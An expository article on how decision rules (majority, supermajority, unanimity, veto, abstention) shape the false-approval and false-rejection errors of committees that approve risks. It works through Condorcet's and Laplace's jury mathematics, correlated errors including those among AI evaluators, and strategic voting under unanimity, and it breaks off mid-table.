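# Voting Rules, Vetoes and Unanimity Requirements in Committees That Approve Risks

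## Decision rules and the two errors a committee can make

A committee that approves risks is a group of people who decide together whether something possibly dangerous goes ahead. Managers at a space agency decide whether a rocket flies, scientific advisers judge whether a journal should print the details of a dangerous experiment, and staff and directors at an AI company decide whether to release a new model to the public. They cannot observe the danger directly, so they rely on test results, expert opinion and their own judgment, any of which can mislead. They also need a rule for combining their judgments into one decision, such as a majority vote or a requirement that everyone agree.

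A committee that approves risks can make two errors: it can approve something dangerous (a false approval) or reject something safe (a false rejection). Economists often call these Type I and Type II errors, but which is which varies from one work to the next. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) calls the rejection of a good project a Type I error, while *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) uses the same label for the adoption of a bad reform. The plain names avoid this confusion. A false approval tends to come to light because the rocket explodes or the patients fall ill, whereas nobody sees that a wrongly cancelled flight would have gone well.

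### The rules

Most decision rules differ in their approval quota, the number of yes votes a proposal needs to pass. A majority is more than half, so a proposal needs nine of 17 votes, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of Robert's Rules of Order, the standard American guide to running meetings. A supermajority is any larger share short of everyone, most often two thirds. The quota can't be rounded down, so a motion with 67 yes votes out of 101 fails because it is just short of two thirds. Some supermajority rules also count population. The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the 27 member states vote on laws, usually requires yes votes from 15 states that together hold at least 65% of the EU's population, according to the Council's *Qualified majority*.

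Under a unanimity rule, a proposal passes only if every member votes yes. A single-member veto lets one member block approval by an explicit act. The best-known holders of such a veto are the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the Council's *Voting System*, a resolution on a matter of substance needs nine yes votes out of fifteen, and a no vote from any of the five defeats it even if all the others vote yes.

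Consensus is a decision taken without a vote when no member sustains an objection. Organisations differ over whose objection counts. The World Trade Organization (WTO), with 166 members, treats a decision as agreed if no member present at the meeting formally objects, so a single government can block it. The trade-law scholar Van den Bossche, in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, describes how a handful of members in February 2025 blocked a request from 66 others to add an agreement on electronic commerce to the WTO's rules. The bodies that write technical standards define consensus more loosely, as the absence of sustained opposition "by any important part of the concerned interests" (Electropedia, *consensus*, 2013). A note to the definition adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity", so a lone objector may lose. At an ordinary meeting under Robert's Rules of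 Order, the chair can ask whether anyone objects to an uncontroversial amendment and declare it adopted if nobody does. An objection only sends the amendment to debate and a vote.

An advisory vote is one that the final decision-maker may ignore, whatever quota the committee uses, including unanimity. Even if the committee votes five to nothing against a launch, the decision-maker can still launch.

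### A committee of five

To illustrate the effect of the quota, suppose a committee has five members, each with an 80% chance of judging a proposal correctly, whether it is dangerous or safe. Members make mistakes independently of one another, and each votes according to their own judgment. Each member therefore votes yes to a dangerous proposal with probability 0.2 and to a safe one with probability 0.8.

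Sah and Stiglitz built their model of committees on this kind of arithmetic. Each member examines the project and reduces a private judgment to a yes or a no, because sharing and reworking everyone's information would cost too much. If there are *n* members, the quota is *k*, and each votes yes with probability *p*, the probability of approval is

$$h(k,n,p)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

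Each term of the sum is the probability of exactly *j* yes votes, which equals the number of ways to choose the *j* members who vote yes multiplied by the probability of any one such voting pattern.

For a dangerous proposal, with *p* = 0.2, the terms that matter are these:

- three yes votes: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0512
- four yes votes: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064
- five yes votes: 0.2⁵ = 0.00032

A majority rule approves in all of these cases, whose probabilities add up to 0.0579, or 5.8%. A quota of four excludes the first case and approves 0.67% of dangerous proposals. Unanimity approves only in the last case, or 0.03% of the time.

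Requiring more yes votes makes the committee more likely to reject a safe proposal. Under a majority rule, at least three of the five members must wrongly vote no, which by the same sum happens 5.8% of the time. Under a quota of four, two mistaken no votes are enough. The probability of exactly two is 10 × 0.2² × 0.8³ = 0.2048, and adding the 0.0579 for three or more gives 26%. Under unanimity, one mistaken no vote is enough, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

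| Approval quota | False approvals (share of dangerous proposals that pass) | False rejections (share of safe proposals that fail) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 (supermajority) | 0.67% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 0.03% | 67% |

The first increase in the quota cuts false approvals by a factor of roughly nine and the second by roughly twenty-one, but each also blocks many more safe proposals. The percentages are calculated separately for dangerous and safe proposals, so the number of errors a committee makes also depends on how common dangerous proposals are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposals are dangerous. Majority rule approves about six of those 100 and blocks 52 of the 900 safe ones. Unanimity approves only about one in 3,000 dangerous proposals, but it blocks about 605 of the safe ones, or two thirds.

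Sah and Stiglitz proved that majority rule is the best quota in a balanced case, where members are equally prone to both errors and a project picked at random would on average break even. The best quota is higher when a false approval is far worse than a false rejection. The very low figures in the table also depend on members making errors independently, since no quota can prevent an error that all five members share.

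In the model, if five levels of management must approve a proposal in turn, it needs five yes votes, so the chain has the same error rates as a unanimous committee of five, though it spends less effort on proposals that fail early. If any one of the five can approve alone, the quota is one, and 67% of dangerous proposals pass. Adding a member without raising the quota makes approval easier, because one more person might vote yes. Adding a sixth member to a five-member committee that needs three yes votes raises false approvals from 5.8% to 9.9%. Under unanimity, the quota grows with the committee, so a sixth member makes approval harder.

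### Silence, abstention and absence

Formally, a unanimity rule is the same as giving every member a veto. If all members must vote yes or no, "approve only if all say yes" and "approve unless someone says no" produce the same decisions. Bouton and colleagues accordingly treat unanimity and consensus as strategically equivalent, with silence counting as consent.

Unanimity and a veto stop being equivalent once a member can do nothing. A member who is undecided, distracted or afraid to speak holds up a proposal under unanimity, because everyone must act to approve it, but lets it through under a veto, because an identifiable person must act to block it. Suppose that each member of the committee of five who thinks a proposal is dangerous speaks up only half of the time. Each member then vetoes a dangerous proposal with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance that all five stay silent and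 it passes is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. That is higher than under a simple majority vote, and compares with 0.03% if every doubter speaks up. If nine doubters in ten speak up, the figure is 0.17%. The protection that a veto offers therefore depends on how willing members are to use it in front of their colleagues, which cannot be inferred from the formal rule.

Abstentions raise a similar problem for majority votes, because their effect depends on how the bylaws define a majority. Under Robert's Rules of Order, an abstention has no effect if the rule refers to votes cast, but it has the same effect as a no if the rule refers to members present or to the whole membership. If two of the five members abstain and the rule counts votes cast, two yes votes out of three are enough, and the committee approves 10.4% of dangerous proposals. If the rule counts members present, approval still takes three yes votes,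 so all three remaining members must agree. False approvals then fall to 0.8%, and false rejections rise to 49%. Two committees whose bylaws both require "a majority" can therefore have very different error rates when members abstain.

In the Council of the European Union, an abstention works as a vote against when the Council decides by qualified majority. On sensitive matters such as foreign policy or the admission of new members, the Council must be unanimous, but an abstention does not prevent a decision, according to the Council's *Unanimity*. "Unanimous" here means only that nobody voted against, so the rule is closer to giving every member a veto than to requiring 27 yes votes.

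The Security Council reached the same result through practice. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes of the permanent members", and Bouton and colleagues read those words as making a permanent member's abstention a veto, but the Council soon stopped applying them that way. In August 1947 the United Kingdom abstained on a resolution about Indonesia and asked the Council not to treat its abstention as a veto. The Procedure of the UN Security Council records that the Council's Syrian president replied that by settled interpretation "an abstention is not considered a veto", and that no member challenged him. By a count that Bouton and colleagues cite, 300 of the 1,068 resolutions that the Council adopted between 1946 and 1997 passed without a yes from all five permanent members. One of them, Resolution 344 of December 1973, passed with all five abstaining.

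A permanent member of the UN Security Council can abstain to withhold support without blocking a resolution, though this makes approval harder because the nine yes votes must then come from the other members. Bouton and colleagues generalise this into a rule under which members may consent, dissent or veto, and a proposal passes if enough members consent and nobody vetoes. In their model, members do at least as well under majority rule with such a veto as under unanimity, and often better, because members with mild doubts can dissent and save the veto for when they are nearly certain. The gain depends on members being unable to share what they know fully and honestly before the vote. If they could do so easily, they could agree on the best decision in discussion, and the voting rule would matter much less.

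### Four questions to ask of any committee

Four features are enough to compare committees: who votes, how many must agree (the quota), what happens if they do not (the default), and who can overrule them. The default matters as much as the quota because it determines the result when the committee cannot decide. In the committee of five, the default is rejection. If the proposal instead went ahead unless the committee voted to stop it, a high quota for stopping it would make false approvals more likely.

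Institutional review boards, which review research on human subjects in the United States, are a good first case because federal regulation settles all four questions in writing. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out who votes. A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project stay out of its review except to supply information, and outside experts may advise but not vote.

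Approval takes a majority of the members present, so an abstention has the same effect as a no vote, and the minutes must record how many members abstained. A meeting is valid if a majority of members attend, including a non-scientist. A board of five can therefore meet with three members, and two yes votes are then enough to approve. If its members were as reliable as those in the example, the false approval rate under the same rule would rise from 5.8% with all five present to 10.4% with three.

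Research that needs the board's approval may not proceed without it, so here too the default is rejection. Under a faster procedure for studies of minimal risk, the chair or a single experienced member can approve a study alone, but only the full board can reject one. The regulation thus accepts a quota of one where the possible harm is small, and a reviewer with doubts can pass the study on to colleagues.

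Officials of the institution may stop research that the board has approved, but they may not approve research that it has not. Research therefore needs both a majority of the board and the officials' consent. With an official who is also right 80% of the time and judges independently, the five-member committee's false approvals would fall from 5.8% to 1.2%, and its false rejections would rise to 25%. If the official could overrule the board in both directions and followed their own judgment, the board's vote would be advisory, and both error rates would be 20%, the same as the official's.

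## Condorcet's tribunal: how many votes a dangerous approval should need

The error rates of a five-member committee show the drawbacks of each quota, but not which quota to choose. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political reformer, worked on that choice in his *Essai* of 1785, a treatise that applied probability theory to majority decisions. He wrote that common sense is enough to see that requiring a larger majority better protects the innocent, but only calculation can show how large it should be.

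Condorcet's hardest case was the criminal court. A court makes a false approval when it convicts an innocent person and a false rejection when it acquits a guilty one. Nobody can reverse a false approval after an execution. Condorcet had taken an interest in such errors for years. *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment* (Daston, 2007) describes his plea in 1775 for a retrial to clear the name of the Chevalier de la Barre, a nineteen-year-old whom the authorities had tortured and executed for blasphemy.

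### The jury theorem

Condorcet's best-known result, the jury theorem, concerns plain majority voting. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with one right answer, each picks it with the same probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. If *p* is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

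The reason becomes clear if two voters join a group of 2*q* + 1. The newcomers can change the outcome only if the existing majority is a single vote and both of them vote against it. Sometimes they rescue a wrong decision and sometimes they overturn a right one. The net change in the chance of a right decision is

$$\binom{2q+1}{q}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^{q+1}\,(2p-1)$$

Every factor except the last is always positive, so adding voters helps if *p* is above one half. As the group grows, the share of right votes settles close to *p*, so a wrong majority becomes very unlikely. If each member is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three members and 94.2% with five.

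If *p* is below one half, the last factor is negative and each added pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the leading French authority on probability in the next generation, warned in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) that the majority will probably be wrong where an assembly knows little about its subject or where the truth runs against an established prejudice, and that a larger assembly is more likely to be wrong. A committee can be in this position without knowing it if no member has seen that kind of danger before.

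Let *p* be each member's chance of judging a proposal correctly. Condorcet worked out that when a decision needs two thirds of the votes in a very large body, the body almost always decides correctly if *p* is above two thirds, and almost never does if *p* is below it. A large committee with a high quota will therefore block nearly every safe proposal unless its members are very good at recognising safety.

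### A risk small enough to ignore

The jury theorem does not say how large a majority a court should require. Condorcet wanted a tribunal to be reliable on average, but he also wanted the accused to be safe in the worst case, when the court convicts by the smallest majority that its rules allow. If guilt and innocence are equally likely before the trial, the odds that a conviction is right are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{m}$$

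where *m* is the margin, the number of votes to convict minus the number to acquit. One vote on each side cancel each other out, so 9 to 3 is worth the same as 6 to 0. The court then has to decide what odds are good enough.

Condorcet looked for a risk of death so small that anyone would accept it without a second thought. According to Daston, his example was crossing from Dover to Calais by packet boat in calm weather, with a sound vessel and a competent crew. He had no reliable statistics for the crossing, so he turned to mortality tables. He put the risk of sudden death within a week at 1 in 30,160 for a person of 37 and 1 in 24,960 for a person of 47. He reasoned that nobody behaves as if the second risk were worse than the first, so people treat the difference, 1 in 144,768, as nothing. A court should therefore be at least 144,767/144,768 sure of a conviction, or 99.9993%.

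The naturalist Buffon had proposed a looser standard, the chance of dying on any given day, which he put at 1 in 10,000. Condorcet rejected it because he insisted that people must accept the risk knowingly and voluntarily, not neglect it because it is habitual and unavoidable. His own substitute meets this condition poorly, since people do not choose to turn 47. The substitute also assumes that people treat equally small risks alike. Daston points to a large body of psychological research that contradicts this, on choices such as driving instead of flying.

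The standard still gives definite quotas. If each judge is right 90% of the time, each vote of margin multiplies the odds that the verdict is right by nine. A margin of five gives odds of 59,049 to 1, below the threshold, and a margin of six gives 531,441 to 1, well above it, so a jury of twelve would need nine votes to convict. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the margin must be at least nine, so a jury of twelve would need eleven votes.

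A high quota lets guilty people go free, and Condorcet's remedy was to enlarge the tribunal while keeping the required margin. If each judge is right 90% of the time and the required margin is six votes, a tribunal of eight needs seven votes to convict and convicts 81% of guilty defendants. A tribunal of twelve needs nine and convicts 97%. A conviction by the minimum margin is equally certain in both tribunals.

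Even so, Condorcet thought that courts should not impose the death penalty at all. However reliable each verdict is, he argued, a long enough series of them will almost certainly include an innocent person. At his own limit of 1 in 144,768, 100,000 executions would have about an even chance of including at least one innocent person. Any committee that decides often has the same problem, because a risk that is tolerable for one approval adds up over many.

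### Laplace and the French jury

Laplace wrote that a court should convict when the proof is strong enough that citizens have less to fear from the court's mistakes than from the crimes that would follow if it let the guilty go. He did not believe that anyone could measure all of this exactly. Condorcet's formula also requires knowing how reliable judges are, and Laplace doubted that anyone knew this.

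Laplace solved this by estimating the judges' reliability, *p*, from the vote. He assumed that, before the vote, *p* was equally likely to have any value between one half and one. A close vote then suggests a hard case in which each judge is little more reliable than a coin toss, while a lopsided vote suggests strong proof. The resulting error rates match the probabilities in a coin-tossing problem. For example, the chance that an 8 to 4 conviction is wrong equals the chance of at least nine heads in thirteen tosses of a fair coin.

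| Votes to convict | Chance that the conviction is wrong, according to Laplace |
|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 65/256 (25%) |
| 8 of 12 | 1,093/8,192 (13%) |
| 9 of 12 | about 1/22 (4.6%) |
| 12 of 12 | 1/8,192 (0.01%) |

French juries could convict with eight votes of twelve, and Laplace thought that the law should require at least nine. When a speaker later told the Chamber of Deputies that one in eight of the people executed on a jury vote of eight to four was innocent, the deputies laughed and loudly denied it. They had some reason to object, because the figure depends on the assumption that half of all defendants brought to trial are innocent, and Laplace himself noted that a juror who votes to acquit often thinks only that the proof is insufficient. Siméon Denis Poisson, Laplace's protégé, later tried to ground the subject in French conviction statistics.

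Condorcet's and Laplace's methods can give very different chances of error for the same vote. If jurors are known to be right 90% of the time, Condorcet's method gives a nine-to-three verdict a 1 in 531,442 chance of being wrong. Laplace's method, which estimates the jurors' reliability from the vote alone, gives about 1 in 22. Laplace also compared twelve unanimous judges with a tribunal of 212 that convicts by 112 to 100. Both have a margin of twelve, so Condorcet's formula gives them the same chance of error, but Laplace put it at 1 in 8,192 for the first and about 1 in 5 for the second.

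The right method depends on whether the committee has a track record. A board that has reviewed thousands of similar cases and learned how they turned out can estimate its members' accuracy and use Condorcet's formula. A committee judging an unprecedented danger is closer to Laplace's position, and it should worry more about a divided vote than the margin alone would suggest.

### Finding the best quota from the loss ratio

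The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) how a group should combine yes-or-no votes from members of different ability. The best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the member's probability of being right, so a member who is right half the time gets no weight. Ruth Ben-Yashar and Nitzan extended the theory in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1997) to cases where one error is worse than the other and where one answer is more likely to be right before anyone votes.

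The rule is easy to derive for members of equal ability. Let π be the probability that a proposal is dangerous before anyone votes. A false rejection costs 1 and a false approval costs *r*, the loss ratio. Suppose that *k* of *n* members vote yes. On a dangerous proposal every yes is a mistake, so a given pattern of votes with *k* yeses has probability (1 − *p*)^*k* *p*^(*n* − *k*). On a safe proposal every no is a mistake, and the same pattern has probability *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*). The committee should approve if the expected loss from approving is no greater than the expected loss from rejecting:

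$$\pi r\,(1-p)^{k}p^{\,n-k}\;\le\;(1-\pi)\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Collecting the terms in *p* on one side gives

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2k-n}\;\ge\;\frac{\pi r}{1-\pi}$$

The exponent 2*k* − *n* is Condorcet's margin, the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes. The left side measures how strongly the votes point to safety. The right side is the strength the committee needs to approve, which grows with the loss ratio and the share of proposals that are dangerous.

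In the committee of five, *p* is 0.8, so *p*/(1 − *p*) is 4. Three yes votes therefore have a strength of 4, four have 64 and five have 1,024. If one proposal in ten is dangerous, the strength required is *r*/9.

| Loss ratio *r* | Strength required | Approval quota |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 4 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 5 of 5 |
| 100,000 | 11,111 | none is high enough |

At a loss ratio of 100, a quota of four is better than unanimity because unanimity blocks too many safe proposals. If a false rejection counts as one unit of loss, then over 1,000 proposals the committee loses 631 units under majority rule, 304 under a quota of four and 608 under unanimity. Majority rule is best up to a loss ratio of 36, a quota of four from there to 576, and unanimity from there to 9,216. Because each additional yes vote raises the strength of the evidence by a factor of sixteen, the committee can choose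 its quota with only a rough estimate of the loss ratio.

At a loss ratio of 100,000, the committee should reject the proposal even if all five members vote yes. Their agreement reduces the chance that the proposal is dangerous from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 9,200, but the expected loss from approving it is still about 11, compared with a loss of 1 from rejecting a safe proposal. No voting rule can fix this, because even a unanimous vote doesn't provide enough evidence. Seven yes votes from seven members would be enough, though requiring all seven would block 79% of safe proposals. Five yes votes would also be enough if each member were right 87% of the time, or if earlier screening had cut the share of dangerous proposals from 10% to 1%.

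The result is very sensitive to the members' ability. If each is right only 60% of the time, five yes votes have a strength of 7.6 and justify approval only up to a loss ratio of 68. John Stuart Mill, who had a low opinion of applying probability theory to verdicts, made the related point that slightly better data are worth more than the most elaborate calculation from poor data.

Which way the members lean also matters. Suppose that five cautious members recognise 95% of dangerous proposals but only 60% of safe ones. Each is twelve times as likely to vote yes on a safe proposal as on a dangerous one, so five yes votes have a strength of about 249,000, enough to approve even at a loss ratio of 100,000. If five enthusiasts instead recognise 95% of safe proposals but only 60% of dangerous ones, their five yes votes have a strength of 76, enough only up to a loss ratio of about 680. But the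 cautious committee would pass fewer than one safe proposal in twelve.

All of these figures assume that members vote sincerely, and members who vote strategically weaken the link between their votes and their evidence.

### When members make the same mistake

The formula also assumes independent errors, which real committees rarely have. Condorcet's theorem makes the same assumption and fits real juries poorly because jurors confer before they decide, as *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2022) points out. Laplace took a unanimous court as very strong evidence of guilt, but only if no common prejudice or passion affected all the judges.

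Pressure to agree can make a unanimous verdict less trustworthy. Condorcet attacked the English practice of confining jurors until they were unanimous, because hunger and boredom gave a sturdy rogue an advantage over an honest but weaker juror. If someone locked up the twenty ablest physicists in Europe until they agreed on a point of doctrine, he wrote, nobody would have any confidence in the result.

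Krishna Ladha showed in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992) that a majority vote can still be more accurate than the average voter when votes are correlated, as long as the correlation is not too high. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann argued in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013) that adding voters improves reliability only up to a ceiling, because voters share the same evidence, and on some questions that evidence misleads most people who examine it. The ceiling depends on how often the evidence points the right way.

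Suppose all five committee members misjudge the same 5% of dangerous proposals, perhaps because they read the same faulty test report, and make independent mistakes on the other 95%, as before. Under unanimity, the false approval rate then rises from 0.032% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00032, or 5.0%. The rates under the other quotas change in the same way.

| Approval quota | False approvals, independent errors | False approvals, 5% shared errors |
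|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.67% | 5.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Unanimity's advantage over majority rule shrinks from about 180-fold to twofold. Requiring five votes instead of four now prevents only about six false approvals per 1,000 dangerous proposals, and it blocks as many safe ones as before. No quota can bring false approvals below 5%, and neither can adding members who read the same report. Engineers call the same limit in backup machines common-cause failure.

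Shared errors also lower the stakes that the committee can safely handle. If one proposal in ten is dangerous and members' errors are independent, unanimity justifies approval up to a loss ratio of 9,216. If members share an error in 5% of dangerous cases, no quota does better than rejecting everything once the loss ratio passes about 118, so the limit falls by a factor of nearly eighty.

Adding an outsider with a veto helps far more than raising the quota. Suppose the committee keeps its quota of four and adds a sixth member with a veto, who is also right 80% of the time but does not share the others' blind spot. False approvals fall to 1.1%, and false rejections are 41%. Requiring unanimity among the original five instead gives 5.0% and 67%. The outsider is no more accurate than the other members, so the whole benefit comes from making different mistakes.

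Shared errors can even make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a divided one. Lachlan Gunn and colleagues analysed this effect in *Too Good to Be True* (2016), using a police line-up as one example. Witnesses often misidentify strangers, so a long run of witnesses is unlikely to choose the same person from a fair line-up, even if that person is guilty. If there is even a small chance that the line-up steers witnesses towards the suspect, a long run of agreement becomes evidence of steering, and confidence in the suspect's guilt falls as more witnesses agree. A rule in the Talmud has a similar effect. It requires a court to acquit a defendant in a capital case if every judge votes to convict.

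Gunn and colleagues found the same problem in cryptography. Software checks whether a large number is prime by repeating a randomised test, and each repetition is supposed to make an error less likely. But a hardware fault can spoil all the repetitions at once, so the real error rate stops falling. Gunn and colleagues calculated that some analyses had understated the error rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

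If the committee of five has a 5% chance of a shared error, a unanimous yes is weaker evidence of safety than a split vote. The chance that the proposal is dangerous is 0.16% after four yes votes and one no, but 1.7% after five yes votes, about ten times as high. A shared error here always deceives all five members, so a single no vote rules it out.

Whether a dissenting vote is reassuring depends on who casts it. Suppose the faulty report can mislead only four of the five members, while the fifth uses separate evidence and is right 80% of the time. If one of the four votes no and everyone else votes yes, the chance of danger is again 0.16%. If only the fifth member votes no, it is 5.3%. The minutes would show 4 to 1 in both cases, so a committee that wants to interpret its votes correctly has to record what evidence each member relied on.

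### Evidence from AI models

Shared error matters more as committees come to rely on AI evaluators. Researchers already use language models to grade other models' answers, and a committee that reads reports from several of them may treat their agreement as independent confirmation. The more often different models make the same mistakes, the less weight their agreement should carry.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of shared error, comparing the answers of more than 350 models. It looks only at questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly, so that agreement on correct answers does not count as shared error. On a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set,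 with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, which would mark several correct models wrong together.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. A committee that replaces weak evaluators with the best ones available may therefore become more accurate while its evaluators' errors become less independent.

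Kim and colleagues also tested models as graders. A grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

In a third test, Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each used a language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all 20. In the simulation, around 20% were. Some of that unanimity is justified, because some applicants fit a job badly, but the result shows that a unanimous verdict from 20 models adds little to the verdict of a few.

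AI models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three competing companies, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the correlation about the same. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

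A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent opinions. If *m* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more such models can't raise that above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1 independent people, and a large crowd of them to about five.

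Majority voting among models can do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. Under the jury theorem, the majority of 15 independent voters who were each right only 70% of the time would be right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no question. The models fell short of this because those that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

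At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a reader who investigated every disagreement among them could have missed an error on at most 1.6%. A person would have had to check every question where the models disagreed, including many that the majority had answered correctly.

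## Unanimous juries: the argument that unanimity can backfire

Condorcet and Laplace assumed that each judge votes according to his own reading of the evidence. In the 1990s, political scientists and economists asked what happens when members also consider what their colleagues' votes imply. They found that a unanimity rule can give members a reason to vote against their own evidence, so a jury that must be unanimous may convict more innocent people than one that decides by majority.

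The argument is about criminal juries, but it applies to any committee that approves risks. As in Condorcet's tribunal, a vote to convict is a yes vote, and convicting an innocent person is a false approval.

### The ten-to-two verdict

English courts began to require unanimous juries in the fourteenth century, about 400 years before the United States ratified the Sixth Amendment's guarantee of trial by jury in 1791. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) traces this history and discusses the two states that did not require unanimity. One vote to acquit was enough to prevent a conviction in federal court and the other 48 states, but Louisiana and Oregon convicted people of serious crimes on the votes of ten out of twelve jurors.

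Louisiana introduced its rule allowing non-unanimous verdicts at a constitutional convention in 1898. One committee chairman said the convention's purpose was to "establish the supremacy of the white race". The delegates knew that the Supreme Court would strike down an open ban on Black jurors, so they chose a quota that let the other jurors outvote Black jurors. Oregon's rule dates from the 1930s and had similar origins in the rise of the Ku Klux Klan.

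In 1972, the Supreme Court upheld Louisiana's and Oregon's rules allowing non-unanimous verdicts, in *Johnson v. Louisiana* and *Apodaca v. Oregon*. Four justices thought unanimity's costs outweighed its benefits, and four thought the Constitution required it in both state and federal trials. Justice Powell, who cast the deciding vote, agreed that the Sixth Amendment requires unanimity but did not think this requirement applied to the states.

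The Court changed course in 2020, when it reversed the conviction of Evangelisto Ramos by six votes to three and held that a jury must be unanimous to convict anyone of a serious offence. A Louisiana jury had voted ten to two to convict Ramos, who was sentenced to life without parole. The same vote would have led to a mistrial almost anywhere else in the country.

The justices in the majority relied on the Sixth Amendment's text and history and declined to weigh unanimity's advantages against its disadvantages. The usual practical argument is that unanimity protects the innocent but lets more guilty people go. In *When Democracy Is Not Self-Government*, the legal scholar Primus (1997) expected that a system without the rule would probably convict more defendants, and thought that a wish to let fewer guilty people escape might explain much of the opposition to the rule.

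A criminal jury usually has twelve members, and all must agree to convict. If they cannot agree on a verdict, the judge declares a mistrial and the prosecution may try again with a new jury. A deadlock therefore counts as neither approval nor rejection. A higher court can overturn a conviction, as it did for Ramos, but not an acquittal.

### A vote that matters only if everyone else agrees

Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that sincere voting can be irrational even when all members want the same outcome. They observed that a vote matters only when it is pivotal. Under unanimity, a member's vote is pivotal only if everyone else has voted yes, since a single no defeats the proposal. A member can therefore vote as if all the others had voted yes, because the vote has no effect otherwise.

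In the committee of five, each member is right 80% of the time. Suppose that dangerous and safe proposals are equally common and that a false approval is nine times as bad as a false rejection. If one member has evidence of danger, that evidence alone makes the odds 4 to 1 that the proposal is dangerous. But if the other four vote sincerely and all say yes, their evidence outweighs the member's own, and the odds become 64 to 1 that the proposal is safe. The member should then vote yes, because approving the proposal has an expected loss of 9/65, or 0.14, while rejecting it has an expected loss of 64/65, or 0.98.

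If every member reasoned like this, they would all always vote yes, and nobody could learn anything from a yes vote. A member with evidence of danger would then have only that evidence to judge by and should vote no. So neither sincere voting nor automatic approval is a Nash equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only their own vote.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, worked out the equilibrium that lies between these extremes. Members with favourable evidence always vote yes, and members with adverse evidence vote yes with some probability σ. A member then votes yes to a dangerous proposal with probability *a* and to a safe one with probability *b*:

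$$a=(1-p)+p\sigma,\qquad b=p+(1-p)\sigma$$

In equilibrium, a member with adverse evidence must be indifferent between yes and no, since otherwise they would always choose the better one. If safe and dangerous proposals are equally common, this requires

$$r\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{n-1}=1$$

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of danger implied by the member's own evidence. The last factor adjusts those odds for the other *n* − 1 members' yes votes, and the loss ratio *r* weights the result by how bad a false approval would be. Jury models usually express *r* as a threshold of reasonable doubt. A juror who requires 90% certainty of guilt has a loss ratio of 9, and one who requires 99.9% has a ratio of 999.

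This worked example for the committee of five is not from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's article. With *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 9, the condition becomes 36(*a*/*b*)⁴ = 1, so *a*/*b* is about 0.41 and σ is about 0.18. A member with evidence of danger therefore votes yes about 18% of the time. Each member votes yes to a dangerous proposal with probability 0.34, up from 0.2 with sincere voting, and the chance that all five do so rises from 0.03% to 0.34⁵, or about 0.46%.

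The fourteenfold rise in false approvals sounds alarming, but the members are worse off if they all vote sincerely. Out of 1,000 proposals, half of them dangerous, the committee would have these losses, counting a false rejection as one unit:

| Quota and voting | False approvals | False rejections | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5, sincere | 0.03% | 67% | 338 |
| 5 of 5, strategic | 0.46% | 59% | 317 |
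| 4 of 5, sincere | 0.67% | 26% | 162 |

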